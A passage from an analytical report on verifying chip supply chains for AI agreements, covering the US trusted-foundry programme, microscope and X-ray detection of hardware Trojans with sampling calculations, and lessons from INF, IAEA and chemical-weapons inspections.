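In May 2020 the department's director of research and engineering for modernisation told an industry forum that the trusted foundry model had failed. The department would instead take a "zero trust" approach, assuming that nothing it buys is safe until validated. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) sets out the reasons officials gave.

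Staffing was the main obstacle to accrediting state-of-the-art fabs. Officials said that these fabs need such specialised engineers that they have to recruit worldwide, so they can't meet the accreditation rules and still compete. No state-of-the-art fab had accreditation as of the inspector general's 2022 report. Export-control law added to the problem, because a company needs a licence for each foreign national who sees the technical data for a chip designed for a weapon.

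Accreditation caused only part of the lag. The department orders many kinds of chips in small quantities, while commercial fabs want orders in the millions. The National Academies concluded that an order of 100,000 chips instead of 10,000 would still be too small, and that the department would struggle to design competitive chips at the newest processes even if manufacturing were free. IBM and GlobalFoundries also gave up advanced manufacturing for business reasons. Accreditation made the lag worse by ruling out the companies that continued it.

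The replacement was called quantifiable assurance. The team buying a chip first lists the ways someone could attack it and estimates the risk from each. It then chooses countermeasures and justifies any risk that remains. Finally, independent experts check that the analysis and the plan are complete and correct. For example, a team that feared a fab might alter a mask could pay a laboratory to image some of the finished chips, then decide whether the chance of missing an altered chip was acceptable.

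Designers can also keep secrets from the fab by using some modern chips whose sensitive functions the customer can program after fabrication. In 2019 the State Department clarified that munitions restrictions do not apply to such a chip while all its defence-specific parts are still unprogrammed. The Pentagon tested such programming on a military GPS receiver. This approach protects the design well, but the fab could still add its own circuit, and someone has to guard the programming site.

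Progress was slow, and the department missed Congress's deadline of 1 January 2021 for new security standards. The department wanted the NSA to lead the work jointly with a navy laboratory and supply the threat analysis, but the agency declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capacity in time. Industry and government reviewers doubted that the department's network of assurance laboratories could handle every custom chip. A small budget does not explain these problems, since the president had requested $243.2 million for secure design and quantifiable assurance in the 2022 financial year alone.

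Officials and the inspector general then disagreed about whether quantifiable assurance had been meant to replace accreditation. In its 2022 comments, the research office wrote that it never had been, and that using an accredited supplier would count as one of the countermeasures. A deputy under secretary added that nobody could plan a transition until the method had been shown to give enough protection. The inspector general replied with 2020 briefing papers in which the office had promised to replace "outdated security protocols" based on the trusted foundry. These papers support the inspector general on the original intention. The office's retreat is also informative because the office had championed the new method.

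### Can testing replace a trusted plant?

*Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), from the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a defence industry group, is the fullest public treatment of the question. NDIA accepts much of the case for zero trust and notes that a supplier's trusted status can make it a target. In the SolarWinds affair, attackers got into government agencies' systems by hiding malware in the product of a software company that many agencies trusted. Under zero trust, a buyer assumes that an enemy is already inside the supply chain, so it keeps checking its suppliers and gives each one only the access it needs. NDIA suggests that suppliers should have to keep demonstrating that they are not stealing designs or making extra chips. Few other proposals in this debate address overproduction.

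But the idea comes from computer networks, and the authors doubt that it transfers well to hardware. A network administrator can cut off a suspicious machine within seconds and reroute the traffic. A chip buyer may have only one possible fab, and can't repair a malicious circuit with a software update. Monitoring a fab also doesn't oblige it to accept the department's small orders.

They call zero trust for hardware "an unproven concept" and want trusted suppliers to remain one of several layers of defence. They object to relying on tests because a tester can't try everything a chip might do beyond its intended functions. Someone could design a Trojan to stay dormant until a rare sequence of inputs arrives. Testers can also look for small changes in power use or timing, but this requires a chip known to be clean for comparison, and ordinary variation between chips can hide the change.

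Two of the paper's eleven authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which had an obvious interest in keeping accreditation. The paper's technical points are sound regardless, but they are arguments against relying on tests alone and don't establish that accredited plants are safe. The DoD Office of Inspector General said it did not assess the effectiveness of either model. If no Trojan from an accredited fab were publicly known, that would be weak evidence of safety, because the same limits on testing make Trojans hard to find.

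The choice between the two methods partly depends on the threat. Clearances and annual reviews are a reasonable defence against a bribed technician. Checks that the buyer carries out on the chips are more useful against a dishonest owner, who can't falsify the results by changing the plant's records.

### Where the programme stands in 2026

Current policy combines the two approaches. The Department of Defense's 2024 instruction requires custom chips for the most important systems to come from accredited suppliers. If none is available, another source can be used only if the head of the military service or agency concerned approves it after weighing the risks. The department's *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025) keeps this preference and adds "evidence-based assurance", which takes into account test results, security features, the origin of licensed circuit blocks and the use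 of an accredited supplier. It also allows DMEA to secure access to state-of-the-art chips through long-term contracts instead of accreditation.

The NSA has since issued similar guidance, according to the chip company Rambus. Under the guidance, programmes must use accredited processes unless they request a waiver, and must assess the risks wherever those processes don't cover a supplier or technology.

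The department has turned to Intel for the newest processes. In 2021 it signed an agreement for Intel to provide foundry services for a prototype programme, and in 2024 it awarded the company $3 billion for a programme called Secure Enclave. The money came from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Blessing presents the award as the department's answer to its need for state-of-the-art chips, alongside the GlobalFoundries contract for older ones. The award is close in size to the ten-year GlobalFoundries contract, which suggests how much a government may have to pay when its orders are too small to interest a leading-edge chipmaker. The award provides funding but does not in itself accredit any plant.

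The accredited fabs that GlobalFoundries advertises use older technology. GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* names two, in Malta, New York, and Burlington, Vermont. Even Malta, the more advanced of the two, is several generations behind the 5- and 3-nanometre TSMC lines that make recent accelerators.

### Applying the model to AI accelerators

The kind of assurance DMEA provides depends on powers that few verifiers have. The US government can withdraw an engineer's clearance if it doubts the engineer, and can use CFIUS to stop a purchase if it doubts the prospective owner. A foreign inspector at a Taiwanese or Chinese fab could look at the same kinds of access logs and mask records, but could not run background checks on the staff or prosecute them.

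Even the United States would have trouble building an accredited supply chain for a modern accelerator. Two of the three main HBM makers are South Korean, and most of the advanced packaging is in Taiwan. Moving fabrication to the United States would remove one obstacle, but a plant there may still depend on engineers who can't get a security clearance.

According to a National Academies committee, the department's security rules would have limited it to the 90-nanometre process if it had designed its own AI chips in 2018, when technology companies were starting to build the infrastructure for large AI models. Chips made on that process would have been useless for such models. The rules apply only to custom chips, so the department can still buy the newest commercial accelerators, but they come from a supply chain that DMEA has not accredited.

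## Checking finished chips against their design

A verifier who can't vet a plant's staff can still take apart some of the chips it makes. Laboratories already do this to find out why a chip failed or whether one company copied another's circuit. The same methods can show whether a chip matches the layout file its designer sent to the fab. The work usually destroys the chip, so the verifier can examine only a sample and has to infer what the other chips are like.

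### From a random sample to a comparison

The plant declares the whole batch before the verifier picks chips from it at random. If the verifier picked first, the plant could make a few chips that match the design for the laboratory and alter the others. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), destructive imaging needs this kind of selection, known as cut-and-choose. One party makes a set of supposedly identical objects, and the other decides which to open and which to use.

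The laboratory opens the package and takes out the die. The transistors lie at the bottom of the die, under a stack of wiring. A scanning electron microscope can resolve details of a few nanometres, but it shows only the surface because electrons don't travel far into the material (Paul Scherrer Institute, *New X-ray world record*). The laboratory therefore has to uncover whatever it wants to see. It can remove the layers one at a time from the top and photograph each, which gives a picture of the complete circuit. It can also grind and etch away the silicon from below and photograph only the lowest layer. This is much cheaper, but it would miss a Trojan that only reroutes a wire higher up.

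The lowest layer is still worth photographing because it shows the chip's logic cells. A logic cell is a small ready-made circuit that does one simple job, such as inverting a signal. Designers build most of a digital chip by placing copies of cells from a library that suits the fab's process and contains perhaps a few hundred types. The layout file records the type and position of every copy.

The microscope takes many small pictures, which software stitches together and aligns with the layout file. The software then crops out each cell and checks whether it looks like the type the file specifies for that position. People examine whatever the software flags.

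### The red team and the blue team

Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested this method in 2023 on four complete chips, made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. They split into a red team that planted changes and a blue team that looked for them without knowing what they were. They assumed that the designer was honest and that the tampering happened at the fab or in transport.

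The red team altered the layout files instead of the chips, which avoided the expense of manufacturing tampered chips. In four places per chip, it replaced a working cell in the file with a filler cell, which only fills a gap. To the blue team, this looked as if someone had added a circuit to the chip. In six other places per chip, it changed the type of a logic cell in the file, which looked as if someone had swapped the cell on the chip. The 40 changes, made at random positions, affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells on the four chips.

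The blue team photographed the chips from below. To find added cells, it searched the filler areas for vias, the small vertical contacts that connect the circuit's layers and appear in the pictures as bright dots. To find swapped cells, it compared each cell with a reference picture of the same cell type. If that was inconclusive, it compared the positions of the vias.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | Swapped cells missed | False alarms (added / swapped) | Microscope time |
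|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 / 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 / 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 4 / 11 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 3 | 17 / 343 | about 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced 360 of the 517 false alarms. Debris or dust affected 161 cells across the four chips. Checking a second copy of the chip should resolve most of these cases, because dust is unlikely to land on the same cell in both copies, while a change in the mask appears on every copy.

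The chips were small. The 28-nanometre one had an area of 0.96 square millimetres, so the microscope needed about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, one microscope would need nearly three and a half years to photograph a single layer of an 800-square-millimetre accelerator die, which is close to the largest that standard lithography can print in one exposure. If false alarms were as frequent per square millimetre as on the 28-nanometre chip, the software would raise about 300,000 of them. Newer processes fit more cells into the same area and need sharper pictures, so both figures are probably too low for this equipment and software.

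### Cells that look alike

The misses at 28 nanometres had at least two possible causes. The pictures were noisier, and the newer library might contain more cells that look alike. A better microscope would fix only the noise. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues re-examined Puschner's pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) to separate the two causes.

For each cell type, they lined up up to 50 pictures and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They then compared pairs of cell types with the same width but different functions, since an attacker could swap these without disturbing the cells around them. The similarity score is the share of vias that line up. If 12 out of 16 do, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the method can't tell the two types apart.

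The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28-nanometre one. Five pairs in the 28-nanometre library scored 1. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries each had one such pair, and the 65-nanometre library had none. Nearly all the look-alikes were logical opposites, where one cell outputs a 1 whenever the other would output a 0.

Dorschel and colleagues conclude that better pictures alone won't solve the problem, and they expect it to get worse in smaller processes. The evidence for that expectation is fairly thin, because they had only one library for each process, and the 40-nanometre library had the fewest close pairs of the three older ones. A 3-nanometre library could be better or worse than the 28-nanometre one, and someone would have to measure it to find out.

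Their method also did better than Puschner's in the original test, finding all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms about swaps fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because the software mistook bright specks for vias. For the 28-nanometre chip, the computing takes about a day on a laptop, plus a few hours of manual review.

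A check that catches every random cell swap may still miss swaps chosen by an attacker. Dorschel and colleagues took the design of a small open-source processor and replaced a handful of cells with look-alikes, so that every program gets the highest access rights. They never manufactured the altered design, but they had pictures of nearly all of its cells from the earlier chips, and the swaps would not have been visible in pictures of that quality.

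Designers can defend against this by leaving the confusable cells out of the chip. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design removed all five identical pairs and increased the chip's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert an excluded cell, but it would no longer resemble the cell that belongs there. The designer has to make this change before fabrication, so a verifier inspecting the finished chip has to accept whatever cells the designer used.

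This defence doesn't address some attacks. A fab could change the doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without altering any visible shape. Special microscope techniques can reveal some doping changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult across a whole die. They consider only an attacker who swaps cells within the library, because they see no practical defence against one who can alter anything. This is a serious limitation for a verifier who suspects the fab's owner.

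### Processes closer to those of AI chips

Recent accelerators use processes of around 5 and 3 nanometres, several generations beyond Puschner's newest chip. Some newer work comes closer to these processes, but none of it repeats the blue team's search on finished chips made with them.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at the 7-nanometre generation that used layouts rather than finished chips. Four teams totalling 23 designers tried to make layouts that left no opening for a Trojan, while three attackers kept trying new ways to insert one. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses, so carefully designed chips still need to be inspected after they are made.

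X-rays could make it much easier to look inside a chip because they pass through silicon. In X-ray ptychography, a narrow beam illuminates many spots on the chip, and a computer reconstructs the structure from the patterns of scattered rays. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports an improvement in resolution from about 15 nanometres, which is too coarse for the transistors in modern chips, to 4 nanometres. Researchers have also used a related X-ray method on AMD Ryzen processors that TSMC made on its 7-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips*. The images reach up to 5 micrometres into the chip, compared with only 10 to 30 nanometres for a transmission electron microscope, which produces images four or five times sharper.

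These images are impressive, but nobody had hidden anything in the chips for the researchers to find. The method also requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays, and the images cover small areas. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) explains that in an earlier experiment by the team behind the 4-nanometre record, the beam lit only a small region of the chip. *BeST* (2026) describes a measurement of part of a 40-nanometre microcontroller at a synchrotron in Hamburg. The researchers first thinned the chip from the back, so a customer could hardly put it back into service.

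Equipment that fits in an ordinary laboratory is much slower. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports cutting the time needed for a three-dimensional image of one region of a 130-nanometre chip from about 240 hours to just over 10. Two hours might have been enough for similar quality. The region measured about 1,200 cubic micrometres. If an 800-square-millimetre die has circuitry 10 micrometres deep, it contains nearly seven million such regions, and one machine would take about 1,500 years to image them at two hours each.

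Infrared imaging is cheaper, and infrared light also passes through silicon. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, used a modified digital camera to photograph chips through their backs while they were still on the circuit board. The method suits small packages that leave the back of the silicon exposed, but an accelerator has a cooler on that side. Infrared light can't resolve individual transistors in a modern chip, so Huang uses it to rule out sizeable blocks of extra circuitry and relies on the chip's self-tests for finer details. At first, he had to focus every picture by hand and pick the sharp ones from dozens of blurry ones. He had refined the technique by 2024, according to his *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*.

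Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, measured the magnetic fields of a working chip instead. Extra circuitry draws current, and a diamond sensor on the chip images the resulting field. One measurement covers a few millimetres and takes between one and five minutes. They tested programmable chips with opened packages, configured with and without Trojans. The smallest trigger circuit they could detect took up 0.5% of the logic. This is hundreds of times the share of cells that Puschner's red team changed, and a Trojan that only swaps cells might not show up.

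Electrical measurements are easier than imaging to apply to a whole shipment. But they are worse at locating a change and may need large samples to limit false alarms, as *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) points out. They are probably most useful for picking out suspicious chips to examine under a microscope. An ordinary performance test, like one a regulator might want before an H200 accelerator is exported, reveals even less about hidden circuits.

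### How many chips to destroy

Suppose that a share p of the chips in a large batch is altered, and that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. A chip picked at random is clean with probability 1 − p. The probability that n chips are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the verifier catches at least one altered chip with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fraction p of the chips are altered, a random sample of n chips has a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ of containing no altered chips. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the verifier needs n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small. That means sampling 299 chips if 1% are altered, or 2,995 if 0.1% are altered. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

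At an illustrative $30,000 per accelerator, 299 chips cost about $9 million and 2,995 cost about $90 million. The verifier can avoid most of this cost by taking bare dies before packaging, because much of an accelerator's price covers memory, packaging and the designer's profit. If each die costs an illustrative $400 to make, 2,995 dies cost about $1.2 million. The verifier can also use dies that failed the electrical test, since they came from the same masks, and these cost even less because the plant would have scrapped them anyway. But the plant decides which dies count as failures, so the sample should also include dies that passed.

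Testing bare dies doesn't cover the memory stacks, and someone could swap dies on the way to the packager. The verifier would need to guard the dies between the two plants or test some packaged chips as well.

The right value of p depends on what the verifier is guarding against. A bank might worry about a backdoor in one card out of a thousand. A state policing an AI agreement could perhaps tolerate a few altered chips, because a secret project would need many. If a rival had to disable the reporting mechanism in a tenth of its chips to gain anything, a sample of 29 chips would be enough.

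These numbers assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises an altered chip only with probability r, each chip it examines reveals tampering with probability rp, and the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ. Puschner's blue team found half of the swapped cells at 28 nanometres. If r is 50% and 1% of chips are altered, a sample of 299 gives a 78% chance of catching one, and the verifier needs 598 to reach 95%. At p = 0.1%, the required sample rises from 2,995 to 5,990.

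Examining more chips helps only if the laboratory misses changes by accident, because of dust or a blurred picture. If an attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, even destructive inspection of the whole batch would not reveal the change. The verifier should therefore find out which cells in the library look alike before choosing the sample size.

Microscope time may be a bigger obstacle than the price of the chips. At the speed of Puschner's 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need about a thousand years to photograph one layer of each of 299 large accelerator dies. Photographing only a one-square-millimetre security block on each die would take about 15 months. That might be reasonable if the verifier mainly wants to know whether the chip's reporting mechanism is genuine, but someone would still have to check how the block connects to the rest of the chip, because it could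 be a decoy.

### Altered masks and parallel delayering

If the plant used one altered mask for the whole batch, every chip has the change (p is 100%), so examining one is enough, provided the laboratory recognises the change. Examining a few more would help the laboratory distinguish the change from dust and random defects.

Ashok and colleagues describe a more cautious attacker, who has a second mask made and uses it for only part of the batch. The extra mask costs money, but the attacker may think it is worth buying if a small sample is likely to miss the altered chips. If ten chips out of 100,000 are altered, the verifier has to destroy about 26,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

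In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest how a laboratory could inspect chips faster. Fabricating a modern chip can involve up to 100 layers, and stripping them away one after another is slow. The laboratory could instead use a separate copy of the chip for each layer, strip each copy to a different depth and photograph them all at once. It could also work on several copies of the same layer, or use many electron beams side by side. They note that some machines for writing masks already have 260,000 beams, though these print patterns and don't inspect chips. They acknowledge that the plan would take more equipment and destroy more chips.

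Parallel delayering works well against an altered mask that affects the whole batch, because the chips are identical and their layers add up to one complete chip, but it works badly against a second mask used on only some of the chips. Each chip is checked at only one layer, so a change confined to layer 40 can be found only in chips stripped to layer 40. To have a 95% chance of catching a change present in 1% of chips (p = 1%), the verifier needs 299 chips per layer, or 29,900 chips if there are 100 layers. At the same illustrative prices, that is about $900 million of finished accelerators or $12 million of bare dies. A verifier who worries about rare tampering should either delayer each sampled chip completely, which takes longer, or photograph only the layer most likely to have been changed, which leaves the other layers unchecked.

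### Checking the plant or the product

Product verification is strongest when the designer is honest and the fab isn't, because the fab's owner can't change a die that is already in the verifier's laboratory. The verifier still needs the right layout file, which should come directly from the designer. Without a trusted reference, the verifier can't tell whether an unusual shape in an image of the die is a Trojan or an unfamiliar part of the design.

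If the designer is also under suspicion, a perfect match isn't enough, because the layout file itself could contain a Trojan. For this case, Baker and colleagues describe an extra step in which analysts reconstruct the circuit from the layout and check that it corresponds to the designer's declared design. Somebody must then search the declared design for backdoors, which is difficult in a chip with billions of transistors. The other way to check the layout is to rerun the design software, but the software doesn't always produce the same result twice, and it can occupy tens of thousands of processor cores for a single chip.

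No examination of declared chips can reveal undeclared ones, so finding a secret batch still requires evidence from the plant or its suppliers.

Site and product verification also expose different secrets. An auditor in a fab may see recipes and other customers' work, while a laboratory that compares a chip with its layout file sees the designer's most valuable document. Puschner's method doesn't need the complete file, since it mainly uses the position and type of each cell. A competitor can already buy an accelerator and delayer it. Baker and colleagues mention reports that thieves have stolen much of the leading AI chip designs, which might reduce the harm from further disclosure, though this is unlikely to reassure a company. A laboratory that both sides supervise, and that reports only whether the chips match, would probably be easier to accept than handing the file to a rival government.

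Certifying a site is usually cheaper than checking its products when many customers can share one audit of the plant. A product check covers only the batch the sample came from, so the expense recurs with every batch. Because the check happens after the chips are made, the owner must either hold them until the laboratory finishes, which is expensive because chips lose value quickly, or ship them and risk a recall.

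For designs that need high assurance, Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with procedural controls, including authenticated layout files, restricted access and traceable changes. They recommend that the designer then exclude cells that could be mistaken for one another and routinely run electrical tests, and they regard microscope inspection as a more expensive addition. This order makes sense for a designer that broadly trusts its fab but fears a dishonest employee. Someone with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about a mask change, so one employee would struggle to arrange it unnoticed. If the owner or the government is behind the change, those people may have orders to keep quiet, and the verifier should rely more on microscope inspection.

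A verifier with access to the fab can also choose a better sample. Altered dies from a second mask are likely to be concentrated on a few wafers. If each wafer yields 40 good dies, a batch of 100,000 accelerators comes from 2,500 wafers. An inspector could take one failed die from each wafer before the plant scraps the rest. This sample would include an altered die even if only one wafer had been printed entirely with the second mask. A random sample of finished chips would need about 7,500 accelerators for a 95% chance of including one from that wafer. A fab that expected this could switch masks partway across a wafer, but it would have to do so with inspectors in the building.

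## Inspections of missile, enrichment and chemical plants

Governments that distrusted each other have inspected factories with secrets to protect. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile plants. International inspectors were already checking uranium enrichment plants by then, and have checked chemical plants since the late 1990s. Inspectors in all these cases usually had a narrow question to answer, such as whether a plant was still shipping a banned missile, and the owners tried to let them answer it without revealing anything else.

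### Watching the gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It also let each country watch one of the other's plants by portal monitoring, the continuous checking of everything that leaves a plant through its gates. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official American history republished by the Federation of American Scientists, up to 30 inspectors could live near the plant and work around the clock for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside.

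The American inspectors went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. The plant there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the length of the second stage, 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, which the inspectors had to detect inside a closed canister.

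The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. The United States offered this plant mainly so that both countries would have to host inspectors. Hercules still made other rocket motors there, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, according to FAS. For the first year, the Soviet team worked mostly by eye, with a tape measure and a measuring rod.

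The detailed rules are in FAS's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989. The plant at Votkinsk had to give 30 minutes' notice before sending out any railcar at least 14 metres long, or any lorry with a cargo section that long. It also had to declare whether the vehicle held a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. The inspectors measured every vehicle and let the shorter ones leave.

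If the plant declared that a long vehicle held no such missile, the inspectors looked inside. Under the treaty's inspection protocol, which FAS also republished, the plant had to prove that any large container or shrouded object was not a banned missile. If the plant declared a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and X-ray its contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened, look at the missile and measure its stages without removing it.

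At Magna, the Soviet inspectors could look into any vehicle able to carry something at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, except lorries carrying explosives such as nitroglycerin. The inspectors could measure each type of explosives lorry once, and after that lorries of that type passed without stopping.

The host countries limited the inspectors' equipment too. Neither side installed an imager at Magna, but the 1989 agreement set requirements for one. Its nominal resolution could be no better than 10 millimetres, and its owner would have to explain which features kept it from imaging the parts of the missile that the two sides had excluded. An imager with 10-millimetre resolution could still have measured the 20-centimetre difference at Votkinsk.

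At other INF sites, inspectors could use radiation detectors. The inspecting country first brought in three, and the host chose one to buy and study for 30 days before deciding whether to allow them. The other two stayed in tamper-evident containers, in a store that neither side could open alone. This procedure reverses the roles in cut-and-choose, because the inspected party takes apart the inspector's equipment.

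An American nurse at the Votkinsk plant wrote that the 30 inspectors lived on about 2.5 acres, had to ask permission a day ahead to leave, and were often refused. They worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building. A government that wants permanent inspectors at a fab has to find people who will accept such conditions for months and who know enough about chips to notice when something is wrong.

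### The X-ray dispute

The Americans planned to X-ray every missile canister with a system called CargoScan. According to FAS, Soviet officials first had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures. Soviet engineers also had to finish the building for it, and the system was not ready until early 1990.

Until then the inspectors could only measure canisters from the outside and open eight a year. Suppose Votkinsk shipped 80 canisters a year (an illustrative number) and hid one SS-20 among them. Eight random openings would have had a 10% chance of finding it. If ten of the 80 had held SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been about 67%. Eight openings a year were therefore a reasonable deterrent against rebuilding a missile force but gave little protection against a single hidden missile.

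In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready. Soviet officials objected to the joint operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the way the machine stored data on magnetic tape. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) described the underlying worry that the machine might photograph more of the missile than was needed to establish its dimensions.

On 1 March the Americans asked to scan a railcar carrying a missile out of the gate, and the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building in the American compound, under constant American observation, while their governments talked. On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking it away. According to FAS, the Americans had the canister opened and looked inside, but two more railcars left that day without a scan. The US secretary of state sent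 a formal protest to the Soviet foreign minister.

Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let the machine serve its purpose. CargoScan was working by the end of March, almost 21 months after the first inspectors arrived. The dispute was about how much the image would show, and engineers could settle it because both governments wanted the treaty to survive. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, finds the same pattern across several treaties. Technical bodies could find solutions when both sides wanted to avoid a political fight, but success often depended more on politics than on technique.

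It emerged that same month that East Germany had 24 SS-23 missiles, another banned type that Votkinsk had once assembled. The Soviet Union said it had handed them over before the treaty took effect. Inspectors at a plant's gate can't count what left before inspections began, so they would also miss accelerators shipped before an agreement started.

The American mission at Votkinsk continued past its original 13 years because of START, a treaty on long-range missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. The task was harder under START. INF inspectors mostly had to confirm that one kind of missile was absent, while the US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* gives START monitors the right to confirm the number and type of every declared item leaving the plant, and that no undeclared items of the same kind leave. START monitoring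 is closer to what a verifier would want at a chip plant.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START or its successor, New START. An undetected failure wouldn't appear in this record, but spies and satellites supplemented the inspectors, so a large hidden programme would have had to evade all three.

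### Inside an enrichment plant

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges connected in groups called cascades. Most power reactors need about 3% to 5%, and a typical bomb needs about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) want to know how the operator has connected the machines and what comes out of them.

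The operators want to hide how the centrifuges work because an inspector who learned too much in a cascade hall could help spread nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in its weapons programme.

Governments argued about access to the halls for more than a decade before the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which brought together six countries with centrifuge technology, produced a model in the early 1980s. Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017) uses British, American and German government papers to show how difficult agreement was even among allies. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran their enrichment business together, yet by late 1981 the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo. The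 bargaining continued after the project produced its model. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the American national laboratory PNNL, a participant recalls still negotiating in 1985.

The compromise was "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade halls, but a few times a year they can ask to enter a hall at short notice. They follow a route agreed beforehand, look for changes in the pipes and valves, and can take radiation measurements. The operator can cover anything that would reveal the design of the centrifuges, or leave it off the route. Short notice matters because it takes time to reconnect cascades to make bomb material and to put them back.

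For the rest of the year the inspectors rely mainly on a material balance, which works because enrichment moves uranium-235 around without creating or destroying it. They weigh the cylinders that enter and leave, and measure the enrichment of their contents. Suppose that a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.711% and turns it into a product at 4% and a waste stream, called tails, at 0.25%. The amount of product should be

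100 × (0.711 − 0.25) / (4 − 0.25) ≈ 12.3 tonnes,

which leaves 87.7 tonnes of tails. The inspectors can check all this without seeing a centrifuge. Seals on the cylinders and cameras in the storage areas help to show that nobody has changed the contents between measurements.

The balance becomes less sensitive to losses as the plant gets bigger. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a first bomb. The 100 tonnes in the example contain 711 kilograms of uranium-235, so a loss of 25 kilograms would be 3.5% of the total. At a plant that takes in 2,000 tonnes, it would be less than 0.2%, which measurement errors could hide.

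An operator can also bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it at night and take out everything that results, and the declared material will still balance. Only someone who visits the cascade hall or notices the undeclared uranium arriving could catch this. Secret lots of wafers would likewise not show up in a fab's accounts.

Operators have sometimes hidden more than inspectors wanted. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant and refused to remove them. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted a compromise that gave its inspectors a better view of the pipes but kept the centrifuges covered. This was probably good enough to check the plant's output, though it made the agency rely more on comparing the amounts of uranium entering and leaving the plant.

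The worst failures happened at sites that inspectors did not visit. The older nuclear inspection system concentrated on sites that states had declared, and Baker notes that it repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb despite inspections, which led governments to give the IAEA much stronger powers in the 1990s. Its inspectors can now follow up evidence of undeclared sites, but they must still protect the host's secrets. The British version of the agreement, published by the UK government (2024), requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets.

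### Managed access at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, affects ordinary businesses much more. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make inks and dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Companies that make or use enough of such chemicals must declare their plants and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

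Counting shipments at the gate would work badly at chemical plants. A working paper from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes a plant that received one raw material in tank wagons and the other through a pipeline, and purified its liquid product in several distillation columns. An inspector outside could have counted the wagons, but would have needed a meter on the pipe and some knowledge of the process to tell how much the plant could make.

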